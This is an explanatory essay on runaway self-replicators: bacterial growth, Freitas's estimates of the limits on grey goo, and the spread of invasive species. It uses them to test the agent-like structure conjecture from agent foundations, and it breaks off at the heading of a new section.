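# Runaway Self-Replicators and the Question of Steering Without a World Model

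## What is a runaway replicator, and why is it a test case for steering?

A replicator is a structure that makes copies of itself out of the material around it. Bacteria are replicators, and so are plants that spread by cloning themselves. A runaway replicator has no internal rule for stopping, so it keeps copying itself until heat, distance, opposition or a shortage of resources stops it. The best-known example is the hypothetical grey goo scenario, in which artificial microscopic replicators convert the living world into copies of themselves. The scenario grew out of the engineer K. Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology in the 1980s.

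Runaway replicators appear to push distant parts of the world reliably into a narrow range of outcomes without a model of that world or any means of planning. This makes them a test case in the theory of agents, where some researchers suspect that anything able to do this must have both.

One cell of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a shallow dish with 20 millilitres of nutrient broth will multiply into tens of billions of cells by the next day, nearly all with the same genome. A bomb that levels a town also transforms its surroundings about as predictably, turning houses, trees and cars into rubble and dust. But almost any arrangement of the debris counts as rubble, and exchanging two bricks doesn't change that. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a cell's atoms yields a working cell, so bacteria soon stop being bacteria if their molecules are exchanged at random. The tens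 of billions of cells in the dish all have arrangements within that fraction.

### How doubling fills a dish

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) defines a kinematic replicator as a manufacturing system that can make an architecturally identical copy of itself. The book reprints Drexler's 1986 description of such a machine, which is a box smaller than a cell. A stubby arm adds atoms to an unfinished copy, and a reader turns the bumps on a molecular tape into arm movements. The machine needs materials, energy and instructions, and the tape must include instructions for copying itself.

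A replicator's feedstock is the material and energy it uses to make copies. For the bacterium, this is the broth. Allen and Waclaw (2018) estimate in *Bacterial growth*, a review for physicists, that making one *E. coli* cell takes roughly 18 billion molecules of glucose.

While feedstock is plentiful, every cell divides in two after a fixed time on average, so the population doubles at regular intervals. If N(0) is the number of cells at the start and T the doubling time, the number at time t is

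N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T).

Under the best conditions T is about 20 minutes for *E. coli*, or three doublings an hour. Starting from one cell, and leaving out the initial lag while the cell adjusts to the broth, the formula gives:

| Time | Doublings | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 12 | 4,096 |
| 8 hours | 24 | about 17 million |
| 12 hours | 36 | about 69 billion |
| 24 hours | 72 | about 4.7 × 10^21 |

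Rich broth supports at most 1 to 5 billion cells per millilitre, according to Allen and Waclaw, so the dish has room for 20 to 100 billion and fills up at around the twelfth hour. Two hours before that it holds one sixty-fourth of the final number. The last row of the table never happens. At 280 femtograms a cell, which is the figure in the same review, it would mean some 1,300 tonnes of bacteria. Drexler's machine follows the same arithmetic. He assumed a billion atoms placed at a million per second, which makes one copy every 1,000 seconds, 36 doublings in ten hours and, as Freitas and Merkle quote him, over 68 billion machines. (Freitas's own figures for grey goo, which take heat and detection into account, are a separate matter.)

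The logistic equation, dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), adds the limit to the growth equation. Here r is the growth rate, about 2.1 per hour, and K is the largest population that the dish supports, which depends largely on the broth. When N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops. Real cells respond to scarcity by switching genes on and off, and Allen and Waclaw note that biologists still argue over the details of how growth ends. So "no internal rule for stopping" is a slight idealisation for bacteria, although they have no response that would halt them at a chosen number while food remains.

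### State spaces, entropy and targets

Comparing the dish with the bomb more exactly requires two terms. A system's state space is the set of all arrangements it could be in. Ten coins in a row, each showing heads or tails, have a state space of 2^10 = 1,024 arrangements. Entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements that fit a description. In base 2, "five heads" has an entropy of about 8 bits because 252 arrangements fit it, and "all heads" has an entropy of zero because only one does.

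Shaking the tray hard gives an 89% chance of ending with between three and seven heads, whatever the coins showed before. That outcome is fairly reliable, but 912 of the 1,024 possible arrangements fit it. The bomb resembles the shaking. A process more like a replicator goes along the row from left to right and turns each coin to match its left-hand neighbour. If the first coin shows heads, all 512 possible arrangements of the other nine lead to all ten coins showing heads.

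That arrangement is the copying rule's target region, which is the small part of the state space into which a process moves a system. The 512 starting arrangements are the target region's basin of attraction. Steering means reliably moving some part of the world into a target region from many starting states. The copying rule does this even though it involves at most two coins at a time.

John Wentworth uses nearly the same notion for what he calls optimization in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, with house-building as his example. Builders can turn many different piles of lumber into the same finished house, and they still build it if somebody moves all the lumber ten feet to the left. He connects this with compression by choosing a code that gives short labels to worlds with a house in them and long labels to the rest, so that the builders shorten their world's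 label by building the house.

Builders know things about the site and make plans. A world model is an internal representation of the surroundings that a system can consult to predict them, like the road map stored in a car's navigation device. A planner is an internal process that takes a goal and returns actions expected to achieve it, like the part of the device that turns a destination into a route. A driver can enter a new destination without changing the map, which suggests that the two parts are separate.

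### The agent-like structure conjecture

Wentworth works in agent foundations, a field that tries to define agents mathematically. The idea that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like internal structure predates his version. *Agent structure problem*, a page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, traces the idea within the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. In 2022 Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a proof or disproof of Wentworth's version, and *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from Kwa's wording. In this version, if a system steers distant things into a "relatively-small chunk of their state space", then it very probably contains a world model and a search process, and the probability approaches 1 as the system's size or optimizing power grows.

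A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, suggested that the premise in Kwa's wording should also require the system to steer *robustly*. Wentworth edited his post to add the word, explaining that he had meant it all along and had not noticed it was missing. Ruthenis also gave the intuition behind the conjecture, which is that to control something at a distance, a system has to manage the chain of causes in between and cancel whatever else acts on the target. Doing this in advance requires prediction, and whatever does the predicting is a world model. If the disturbances are of kinds the system has never encountered, it also needs a general way of finding new responses, which is a planner.

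"Far away" has a technical meaning here. The definition treats the world as a network of variables, with links wherever one directly affects another, and the system as one part of that network. A Markov blanket is a set of variables separating an inside from an outside, such that once you know the blanket's state, learning more about the inside tells you nothing more about the outside. Wentworth treats a variable as far away when many nested Markov blankets separate it from the system. In the dish, rings of broth around the first cell act as nested blankets, because the cell's influence on the rim has to pass through every ring.

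Wentworth defines the two internal parts fairly strictly. A search process is a subsystem that accepts a goal from a broad range of goals and returns a plan. It interacts with the rest of the system only through the goal and the plan, which form a Markov blanket around it. He distinguishes this from brute-force search, which runs through all possible actions. The world model is a separate data structure that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, though he is less sure what those queries look like. The isolation need only hold statistically. For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the model doesn't violate the definition, because it brings in no information.

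These are claims about how a system works inside, and Wentworth does not accept a proof that it behaves *as if* it had a model. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Dovetail's attempt to state the problem more exactly, gives two examples that show why. A robot that follows the left-hand wall will get through any loop-free maze without a map. A look-up table that lists the right action for every series of observations can match any agent's performance, though it has little structure. Dovetail would exclude the wall-follower by testing systems in more varied environments, and the table by limiting the length of a system's description, since tables grow exponentially with the length of the task.

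The limit on length does not exclude replicators. The genome of *E. coli* has about 4.5 million base pairs, or little more than a megabyte at two bits each. The requirement for varied environments is more likely to exclude them, because a bacterium that fills a dish of broth does nothing in a dish of sand.

### The reply to the bomb

In the comments under Wentworth's post, the researcher Alex Flint offered several naive counterexamples, starting with a nuclear bomb. A bomb very robustly changes many far-away objects, and it has neither a world model nor a planner. But Flint noted that it drives those objects into a high-entropy configuration, which is perhaps not a small part of the state space. Another commenter, Eigil Rischel, said more firmly that being a large part of the state space is basically what "high entropy" means. The bomb therefore doesn't meet the conjecture's premise and can't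 be a counterexample. Someone else had proposed a black hole, which draws in matter from all sides and is mostly vacuum. Physicists assign black holes an enormous entropy, so the same reply seems to apply to them.

This does not rule out the dish as an example. According to figures collected by Allen and Waclaw, each cell contains over two million protein molecules of about 1,850 kinds, together with the genome that specifies them. At the cells' mutation rate of about 2 × 10^-10 per base pair, copying the genome introduces an error roughly once in 1,100 times. Very many arrangements of the atoms in the original broth contain tens of billions of cells built to this pattern, since the cells can lie anywhere and point in any direction, but these are a vanishingly small share of all possible arrangements. The process also gives off heat and waste, and the total entropy of the dish and its surroundings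 still rises. The conjecture, however, concerns the part of the world that the system steers, where the copies are orderly.

Flint's list also included a pathogen, which is closer to a replicator than the bomb is and drew its own replies, mostly about immune systems. Adam Jermyn replied to the bomb example that it involved an element of brute force, since hardly anything withstands that much energy. He suggested that the theorem might have to require actions specific to the starting situation, whereas a bomb does the same thing wherever it goes off. It is less clear whether replicators would meet this requirement. Drexler's machine runs the same tape every time, but a bacterium adjusts its proteins to the nutrients it meets. Jermyn's requirement would be an addition to the conjecture, while Rischel's reply relied only on what the conjecture already included.

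### Small region, steering, goal

Whether a replicator refutes the conjecture depends partly on whether its output is a small region. Smallness is relative to a description and to a baseline, which is the probability distribution used to judge how improbable an outcome is. Careless choices of either make the test too easy to pass. *Defining optimization*, another of Dovetail's pages, points out that if the exact outcome of any process could be called its target, every process would hit a target of size one. It also gives the example of a bottle of water. Without a cap the water could end up anywhere, and with a cap it stays in a small space, yet nobody would call the cap an optimizer. To refute the conjecture, a replicator must show more optimization than a bottle cap does, so optimization needs to be measured in bits.

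Even if the region is small, it is a further question whether reaching it counts as steering. Flint's *The ground of optimization* sets a fairly low bar. A system qualifies if it tends towards a small set of configurations from a broad basin of attraction and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies weakly. The dish qualifies more convincingly, because if you remove 99% of the cells in mid-growth, the rest make up the loss in under two and a half hours, as long as there is food. *Defining optimization* accepts even very simple attractors as optimizers and looks for the interesting ones among agents. It also allows optimization to be temporary, as it must be in the dish, since the standard growth curve in *Survival guide*, an article on starving *E. coli*, has a death phase after the plateau.

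Wentworth's premise is stricter than Flint's definition because it requires the target to be far away. This requirement is harder to apply to replicators than to bombs, because the distance depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the first cell, the rim of the dish is far away in space and time. If it is the whole growing population, some cells are already next to the broth at the rim by the time they convert it into more bacteria, and each cell acts only on its immediate surroundings. Flint avoids this problem by treating the engine and the thing it works on as one system, but Wentworth cannot, because his conjecture is about what one part of the world contains when it controls another.

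On Flint's account, steering doesn't imply a goal. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards its full size, and he counts it as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent. Someone could therefore grant that the bacteria steer the dish and still deny that they have a goal. But the conjecture is wrong about any system that steers in the required sense without a world model or a planner, whether or not it has a goal.

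When Flint asked whether a single system that steers without modelling or planning would be enough to disprove the claim, Wentworth answered that it could be in principle, but that he would not be surprised to look at a counterexample and find that the problem description had missed something. He sets a higher bar for disproof than for proof. A proof may use any mathematical framework that plausibly fits the real world, but a disproof has to show that nothing basically like the claim is true in any of those frameworks, much as Gödel's incompleteness theorem carries over from one system of arithmetic to every other that is expressive enough. The claim also has no exact statement yet, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* does not even call it a conjecture in the mathematical sense, because nobody has defined most of the objects it refers to.

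This is reasonable for an idea at such an early stage, and the word "robustly" came into the premise this way. The risk is that, with enough added conditions, only systems that model and plan would satisfy the premise, which would make the conjecture trivially true. Wentworth allows solvers to add conditions, admits that whether a condition is too restrictive is a very subjective call, and wants whoever judges a solution to explain their reasoning.

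## How would grey goo spread, and what would limit it?

Drexler set out the scenario in *Engines of Creation* (1986), his popular book on nanotechnology. He imagined artificial "plants" that would crowd out real ones, and tough "bacteria" that could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Nobody has built such a device, so every number describing one is an engineering estimate.

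For fourteen years, discussion of grey goo included few numbers. Members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, discussed regulation through the 1990s. According to Freitas and Merkle, the institute issued formal guidelines in 1999 and 2000. In April 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the alarm with an essay in *Wired*. The same month, Freitas (2000) published what he called a first effort at a quantitative analysis, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. "Ecophagy" is his word for the consumption of an ecosystem by replicators.

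### Two hours without limits

Freitas assumes a device made mostly of diamond-like carbon. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Living matter also supplies energy, while ordinary rock supplies almost none. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock yields less than a millionth of a watt, but existing designs for such machines need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre. The scenario therefore concerns the living world and not the whole planet.

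He puts the Earth's total biomass at 5 × 10^15 kg. If all its carbon went into replicators, they would have a mass of about 1.2 × 10^15 kg, and the other three quarters of the biomass would become what he calls lifeless chemical sludge.

His minimal replicator has two of Drexler's molecular arms, at 4 million atoms each, and a simple computer. With the supporting parts it comes to about 70 million atoms and 1.7 × 10^-18 kg, roughly the mass of the smallest cells thought able to live independently. Each arm places about a million molecules per second, which suggests a replication time of about 100 seconds. The total mass then grows as

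M(t) = M(0) × e^(t/τ),

where M(0) is the mass of the first device and τ is the replication time. Solving for the time to reach the final mass gives

t = τ × ln(M_final / M(0)) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10^15 / 1.7 × 10^-18) = 100 × ln(7 × 10^32) ≈ 7,600 seconds,

or a little over two hours. The formula assumes that every part of an unfinished copy starts work as soon as it is in place. If each copy has to be complete before it starts building, the mass doubles every 100 seconds and needs about 109 doublings, which takes three hours.

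The starting amount hardly matters because the time depends on its logarithm. Releasing a million devices instead of one saves only 23 minutes. The replication time matters a great deal. If τ were one second, the whole process would take 76 seconds. Freitas thinks that speed is probably unachievable because arms moving so fast would give off far more heat and make more mistakes.

### Distance and scarce elements

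Two hours is far too short for replicators to drift around the world. From a single release site, they have to travel 20,000 km, half the Earth's circumference. At 10 metres per second, about the average wind speed, that takes more than three weeks.

Once the devices in the middle of a patch have used up everything around them, only those at the edge can copy themselves. If the edge advances at a constant speed, the area then grows with the square of the time instead of exponentially. Freitas and Merkle describe an extreme case in which hexagonal replicators sit side by side on a flat surface and cannot move. Neighbours soon block all six sides of the older units, and exponential growth ends after five generations.

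More release sites would shorten the journey. With a million of them, spaced evenly about 20 km apart, the replicators could cover the gaps in about 40 minutes. Freitas imagines aircraft scattering the replicators and concludes that distance alone doesn't rule out a very fast conversion. But in that scenario, someone with aircraft and a map has already carried them most of the distance, and each population only has to consume what is near it, so the release would be a poor example of a replicator steering distant things.

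Shortages of particular elements would also slow replication. The published designs for nanomachine parts that Freitas examined contain 3.65% to 7.98% sulphur by weight, whereas the human body, which he takes as typical of living matter, contains about 0.2%. A replicator built to these designs would have to process 19 to 41 times its own mass of living matter to collect enough sulphur. In the worst case, the replication time would rise from 100 seconds to 4,100, and the two hours would become about three and a half days. He expects that designers could avoid most such shortages by choosing other materials, so this limit, unlike the next one, depends on the design.

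### Waste heat

Assembling molecules gives off heat. Freitas assumes 100 megajoules for every kilogram of replicator, which is Drexler's estimate for designs that make no special effort to save energy. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when it is warmer. In balance,

P_replicators + P_sun = 4πR² × ε × σ × T⁴.

Here R is the Earth's radius, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and ε is the surface's efficiency as a radiator, which he sets at 0.97. The right-hand side equals 2.8 × 10^7 × T⁴ watts, with T in kelvin. Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10^17 watts, so without replicators the temperature is 281 K, or 8°C. That is somewhat colder than the real average because the model leaves out greenhouse gases.

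At 285 K, four degrees warmer, the Earth radiates nearly 1.85 × 10^17 watts, which leaves room for about 10^16 watts of waste heat. Freitas chose four degrees because he judged it to be near the threshold at which climatologists would notice at once. He then calculates how long the final doubling of the replicators would have to take to stay within the 10^16 watts. He multiplies 100 megajoules per kilogram by the entire biomass to get the heat of this doubling, 5 × 10^23 joules. Dividing by 10^16 watts gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

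The result depends strongly on the temperature allowed and on the energy used per kilogram:

| Average temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27°C) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100°C) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Heat would limit the replicators long before the last doubling. A population that copies itself every 100 seconds, using 100 megajoules per kilogram, gives off a million watts per kilogram. At 300 K, the Earth can shed about 5 × 10^16 watts beyond what it receives from the sun, which is the heat that 5 × 10^10 kg of replicators would produce. That mass is only 0.001% of the Earth's biomass, and the descendants of one device would reach it in under two hours.

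From then on the total rate of building cannot rise, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Freitas counts about 17 more doublings. If the last takes time t, the earlier ones take t/2, t/4 and so on, and the whole series takes about 2t. At 300 K this comes to 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about seven months. The 20 months at 285 K cover only the last doubling, so the whole series at that temperature would take more than three years.

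These times are probably too long, because the heat total looks too high. Less than a quarter of the biomass ever becomes replicators, and only half of those are built in the last doubling. Counting just the 6 × 10^14 kg built in that doubling gives 6 × 10^22 joules, which would cut the 20 months to about ten weeks. Freitas also estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the total he used for his table.

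Absorbing that much energy would warm the oceans by about a hundredth of a degree. But the replicators would be touching the plants they were eating, not the sea, and air is a good insulator. If the heat stayed in the replicators and their food, it would raise their temperature by thousands of degrees.

A replicator with no rule for stopping would keep copying itself at full speed even as the Earth's average temperature rose above 285 K, because nothing in its copying cycle responds to that temperature. It would continue until the water in its feedstock boiled at 373 K or wood caught fire at around 500 K. Much of the living world would then become steam and ash rather than copies. To follow the 20-month schedule, the devices would have to slow down as their surroundings warmed. A device that simply copied itself every 20 months from the start would need about 180 years for its 109 doublings.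 Plants would grow back in the meantime, and Freitas estimates that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass a year to outpace them.

### Dust that blocks its own sunlight

Freitas also considers replicators that don't eat living things. "Grey dust" would float in the air, take its materials from nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide and water vapour, and run on sunlight. He thinks building a replicator almost entirely from the four elements in these gases would be very difficult, though theoretically possible.

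Carbon is the hardest of the four to collect. A device with a radius of one micrometre would need about 12,000 seconds to gather enough, and at least as long to gather the energy. Smaller devices would be faster, but ultraviolet light would soon destroy them without a shield. With a graphite shell about 215 nanometres thick, the smallest workable radius is about 275 nanometres and the replication time about 2,750 seconds, or 46 minutes.

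Ignoring the time it takes to spread, dust that started as one device would need two days to reach a combined cross-section equal to the Earth's surface area. It would grow from 1% of that area to all of it in the last three and a half hours. After that, new devices would mostly shade other devices, so the total sunlight they catch would stop growing and their combined building rate would level off at about 140,000 tonnes per second. Freitas calls this the opacity brake effect. Using up the remaining carbon in the atmosphere would take another 72 days, compared with about six hours if growth had stayed exponential.

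Growth would slow more gradually than this suggests, because randomly scattered dust with that cross-section still lets about 37% of direct sunlight through. The slowdown would do little for the plants underneath, which would already have lost most of their direct light. As with waste heat, a fixed supply of energy for the whole population makes growth linear instead of exponential, but doesn't stop it.

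In two further cases, the replicators would not feed on living matter at first. "Grey plankton" would grow on methane stored in the seabed, and "grey lichen" would cover bare rock and run on sunlight. Growing as fast as sunlight allows, the lichen would take 2.6 years to match the mass of all life on Earth.

### Would there be time to respond?

Freitas concluded that every case he had examined could be detected early enough for an effective defence. He recommended a moratorium on artificial life experiments in non-biological hardware and constant infrared monitoring by satellite. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to a mailing list within weeks, the programmer Hal Finney (2000) thanked him for the hard numbers but called the conclusion "highly misleading".

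Part of the objection was that the 20-month figure assumes replicators trying to take over the biosphere without anyone noticing. Finney thought this absurd, since people would notice the loss of New York regardless of temperature readings. He also questioned the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had meant it for designs in which saving energy was not a priority, but anyone building a stealthy replicator would try to save energy. Green plants use 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven-month estimate would fall to three weeks.

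Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper and prepared its web version, replied the next day in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (Bradbury, 2000). He agreed that the 20-month scenario was unrealistic and said that the paper's purpose was to define limits. He maintained that saving energy means working slowly, through nearly reversible steps, and he knew of no evidence that a machine could be both fast and efficient. He thought early nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve.

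Both men were arguing about machines that nobody had designed in detail, and Bradbury's lack of evidence does not show that a barrier exists. But Finney went too far when he added that with Drexler's best theoretical figure, 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, everything would be over in minutes, perhaps as few as 76 seconds. The 76 seconds come from assuming a one-second replication time and ignoring heat. By Freitas's table, the last doubling alone would take about 17 minutes at that energy figure if water was not to boil.

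Finney also complained that detecting an outbreak is not the same as defeating it. One defence in the paper uses 10^21 monitoring robots to visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. He pointed out the mismatch between defenders this capable and attackers less efficient than plants. He wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone could build such a system.

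Bradbury answered that defence could begin with existing instruments for measuring heat and atmospheric gases, and that destroying a delicate machine takes much less energy than building one. He argued that with weapons ready in advance, the response would take days or weeks, so it would matter little whether the warning came seven or twenty months ahead. He admitted that the paper assumed defenders and attackers of roughly equal sophistication without discussing this properly, and he agreed with Finney that the matter was not settled. After this exchange, heat still limits speed for a given efficiency, but the exchange does not establish that the defence would be ready, which depends on what people do beforehand.

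### Accident, design and the 2004 paper

The literature from this period largely agrees that grey goo is unlikely to arise by accident. Freitas judged that replicators capable of consuming the biosphere were "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident". They would require a long and deliberate effort, or experiments that set out to create general-purpose artificial life. Freitas and Merkle quote a list of requirements for grey goo from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the field's dangers. The device must move through the environment, have a shell that protects it from chemicals and ultraviolet light, carry a full set of blueprints and a computer to read them, break down random chemicals into simple feedstock, and build new devices from that feedstock. The center concluded that molecular manufacturing carried no risk of producing this combination by accident,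 though someone might do it on purpose.

In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe exponential manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, they argue that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. Nanofactories that can't move about, live off natural resources or mutate could do the work instead. The tiny fabricators inside them would be inert outside the factory. Production could still grow exponentially, since factories could make more factories, but only with supplies and instructions from people.

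Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, argued that nobody has a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require, because factories are simpler and more efficient. But he wrote that physical law does not forbid runaway replication. He called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from what people might deliberately do with nanotechnology, particularly in military competition. He wished he had described a desktop machine with a fan and small rubber feet from the start, and had picked a less catchy name than grey goo.

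The case against grey goo in the 2004 paper is therefore mostly about incentives. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, replied that somebody may still build a device that is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary. He wanted a ban on the dangerous kinds of system, as Phoenix and Drexler had. Brad Templeton's blog post *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* reports a different worry from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who suspected that the move away from replicators was largely political and that the world would need benign replicators to fight malicious ones. Templeton thought that factories built in advance would do better against a small outbreak, because they could make huge numbers of non-replicating defenders before the first replicator had finished its first copy.

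### How blind could it be?

Grey goo can serve as an example of steering without a world model if it is possible and its replicators have no world model. The more kinds of matter a replicator eats, the harder it is to do without one. Wood, skin and bacteria are chemically very different, so an omnivorous replicator has to identify what it is holding and process it accordingly. Freitas found it difficult to imagine such a replicator being much simpler than his 70-million-atom device with its onboard computer. Natural bacteria digest a limited range of foods and tolerate only certain temperatures and levels of acidity.

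A replicator could recognise food without a world model, since a fixed list of rules could pair each type of molecule with a way of taking it apart. The behaviours that would make replicators harder to detect or stop are more demanding. To hold the planet's warming to four degrees, they would need some response to heat. Freitas also describes a malicious version that multiplies in secret until it reaches a critical number, then stops copying and starts destroying. These devices would need some way to detect when they had reached that number, even if it was only a generation counter.

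A replicator that eats one uniform material can be much simpler. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk might come from such devices living on tyre rubber and asphalt. The world's roads contain about 3 × 10^13 kg of asphalt, equal to 0.6% of global biomass. Traffic would carry the replicators from place to place, so they would not need to navigate. Cotton, polyester, the insulation on electrical wiring and paper money are similar targets.

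Grey dust could need even less information about its surroundings, because air has almost the same composition everywhere. In Freitas's calculation, binding sites cover a tenth of the device's surface and catch one in every hundred gas molecules that hit them. The molecules reach the device by chance, and the wind carries the device from place to place.

Size also limits how much information a replicator could store. Even if each of the 70 million atoms in the minimal device stored one bit, the device would hold less than nine megabytes, and the same atoms must also form its arms, power supply and computer.

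## What do real runaway organisms do, and what order do they leave?

Nobody has seen grey goo, but biologists have tracked many living replicators as they spread into new territory. Four well-studied examples are a crayfish that clones itself, a cancer that passes from dog to dog, a fungus that kills frogs, and the cane toad. They differ in how alike their copies are, how much of their surroundings they sense, and what has stopped or slowed them.

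### How a front advances without a map

The standard model of biological spread combines growth with random movement. Fisher (1937), in *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes*, analysed it for a useful gene spreading through a population that lives along a line, such as a coast. Skellam (1951), in *Random Dispersal in Theoretical Populations*, applied the same kind of mathematics to plants and animals spreading over open country. In one dimension the equation is

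∂n/∂t = D × ∂²n/∂x² + rn(1 − n/K).

Here n is the population density at place x and time t. The last term is the logistic growth that fills the bacterial dish, and r is the growth rate while space is plentiful. D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly individuals scatter. If an animal wanders at random over a surface for a time t, the average squared distance from its starting point is 4Dt. The population forms a front that settles down to a steady speed of

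v = 2√(rD).

Skellam found the speed with a short argument. A population that starts with one individual grows to e^(rt) after time t. Random movement spreads the descendants in a bell-shaped cloud, and the share of them farther than R from the origin is e^(−R²/4Dt). Skellam put the edge at the distance beyond which you would expect to find only one individual. The share beyond it is then one in e^(rt), so R²/4Dt = rt, which gives R = 2t√(rD). The edge moves outwards at a constant speed because growth adds more individuals every year to make the rare long journeys. Without growth, the cloud would widen only with the square root of time.

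Suppose a population has r = 1 per year, so it grows 2.7-fold annually, and its members typically end each year 10 km from where they began it. Then 4D is 100 km² per year, D is 25, and the front advances at 2√25 = 10 km per year. After 25 years the front is 250 km out, while a single animal wandering for the same time would typically be only 50 km from its starting point. Quadrupling either r or D doubles the speed of the front.

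None of these animals needs to know where the front is, and as many walk back towards the centre as away from it. Those that walk back reach places that are already full, where births only balance deaths, while those that walk outwards reach empty ground and multiply. This growth moves the front steadily outwards, even though the animals' movement is undirected.

Skellam compared the model with the spread of the muskrat, a North American rodent that people introduced to central Europe in 1905. If a population spreads at a constant speed, the square root of the area it occupies should rise in a straight line over time. Skellam found that maps of the muskrat's range illustrated the theory well.

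The model can also show when an organism must have had help spreading. Oaks apparently spread about 600 miles north through Britain after the last ice age. Skellam used deliberately generous figures of 300 generations and nine million mature offspring per tree. Even then, the typical distance between a parent and its offspring had to be at least half a mile. Acorns don't fall that far, so he concluded that animals such as rooks must have carried them, unless some oaks had survived the ice in sheltered valleys.

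Wandering blindly can also drive a population extinct. Skellam considered a strip of good habitat with deadly conditions on both sides and animals that don't turn back at the boundary. If the strip is narrower than π√(D/r), animals wander out faster than births can replace them. In the example above, this critical width is about 16 km.

Real organisms often break the model's assumption about movement. Seeds and animals commonly make more very short and very long moves than a bell curve predicts. The rare long jumps start new populations ahead of the front, so it can advance much faster than the formula predicts. Some of the longest jumps happen when people transport the organisms.

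### A crayfish that clones itself

All marbled crayfish seem to descend from one animal. Its parents were slough crayfish, a sexually reproducing species from Florida and southern Georgia. One parent contributed two sets of chromosomes instead of one, so the offspring had three, and it could reproduce alone. In *Biological Synopsis of the Marbled Crayfish (Procambarus virginalis)*, a review for Canada's fisheries department, Van Mierlo, Crew and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that this happened between 1986 and 1990, probably in captivity. Marbled crayfish appeared in the German aquarium trade in 1995. They are all female and carry from about 50 to more than 500 eggs at a time. The eggs develop without fertilisation, so one unwanted pet left in a pond can found a population.

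Marbled crayfish clones are extremely alike genetically. A comparison of about a fifth of the genome in eleven animals from Germany, Madagascar and captive stocks found only 416 single-letter differences in DNA. No animal had more than four changes that would alter a protein. The differences are growing, however. *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation* reports systematic differences between geographically separate populations.

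Marbled crayfish vary more in their bodies than in their genes. Van Mierlo and colleagues describe brown, red and blue animals, with the color apparently depending on food and rearing conditions. Crayfish from different waters also have different patterns of DNA methylation, chemical marks on DNA that can affect how active a gene is. When researchers moved adults from a laboratory to a fish farm, the marks changed within a month. Many biologists suspect that such changes help genetically identical animals adjust to different conditions. But Andriantsoa, Tönges and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* that nobody had yet shown that methylation contributes to the adjustment.

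Marbled crayfish are only known to respond to conditions close by. In water with little oxygen, a crayfish can lie on its side at the surface and push a mixture of air and water through its gills. In one outdoor experiment, the animals stopped feeding when the water fell below 10°C. These responses help a crayfish survive where it is, but they don't require any information about other lakes.

The clone has nevertheless spread very fast on Madagascar. It was in the markets of the capital, Antananarivo, by 2005. Field collections and DNA tests suggest that its range grew from about 1,000 km² in 2007 to more than 100,000 km² in 2017. If both areas were circles, the radius would have grown from 18 to 178 km, or 16 km per year. Most of the animals are 3 to 8 cm long, so they are unlikely to have spread that far by walking alone.

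Andriantsoa and colleagues found that people were moving the marbled crayfish. Farmers keep them in rice fields, and traders pack 60 to 80 kg of live animals into one large bag. At the median market weight of 4.8 grams, a bag holds between 12,500 and 17,000 crayfish, and any adult that escapes could start a new population. Because the traders know the roads and markets, the spread across the island is a weaker example of blind steering than it looks on a map. The same is true of Freitas's scenario in which aircraft scatter grey goo. But the traders are trying to sell food, and filling the island's lakes with crayfish is a side effect.

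Once they arrive, the animals survive with little help in very different habitats. Andriantsoa and colleagues caught them at elevations from 3 to 1,491 metres, including in a polluted city lake and in a rice field where the water was 37°C.

Cold and salt are more effective barriers. Van Mierlo and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers moved crayfish suddenly from water at 20°C into colder tanks. All of them died within two weeks at 2°C and within seven weeks at 4°C, but most survived at 6°C. In a separate test, crayfish failed to reproduce in water with 6 parts of salt per thousand, about a sixth of the level in the sea. Despite the winters, they have established populations in Europe as far north as Germany and Poland.

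People have had limited success in stopping marbled crayfish. Madagascar banned the transport of live ones, which held back the trade at first, but they later became a common food. In Burlington, Ontario, a working group drained an infested pond in the winters of 2022, 2023 and 2024. It was still trying to get rid of the crayfish in November 2025.

### A tumour thousands of years older than its hosts

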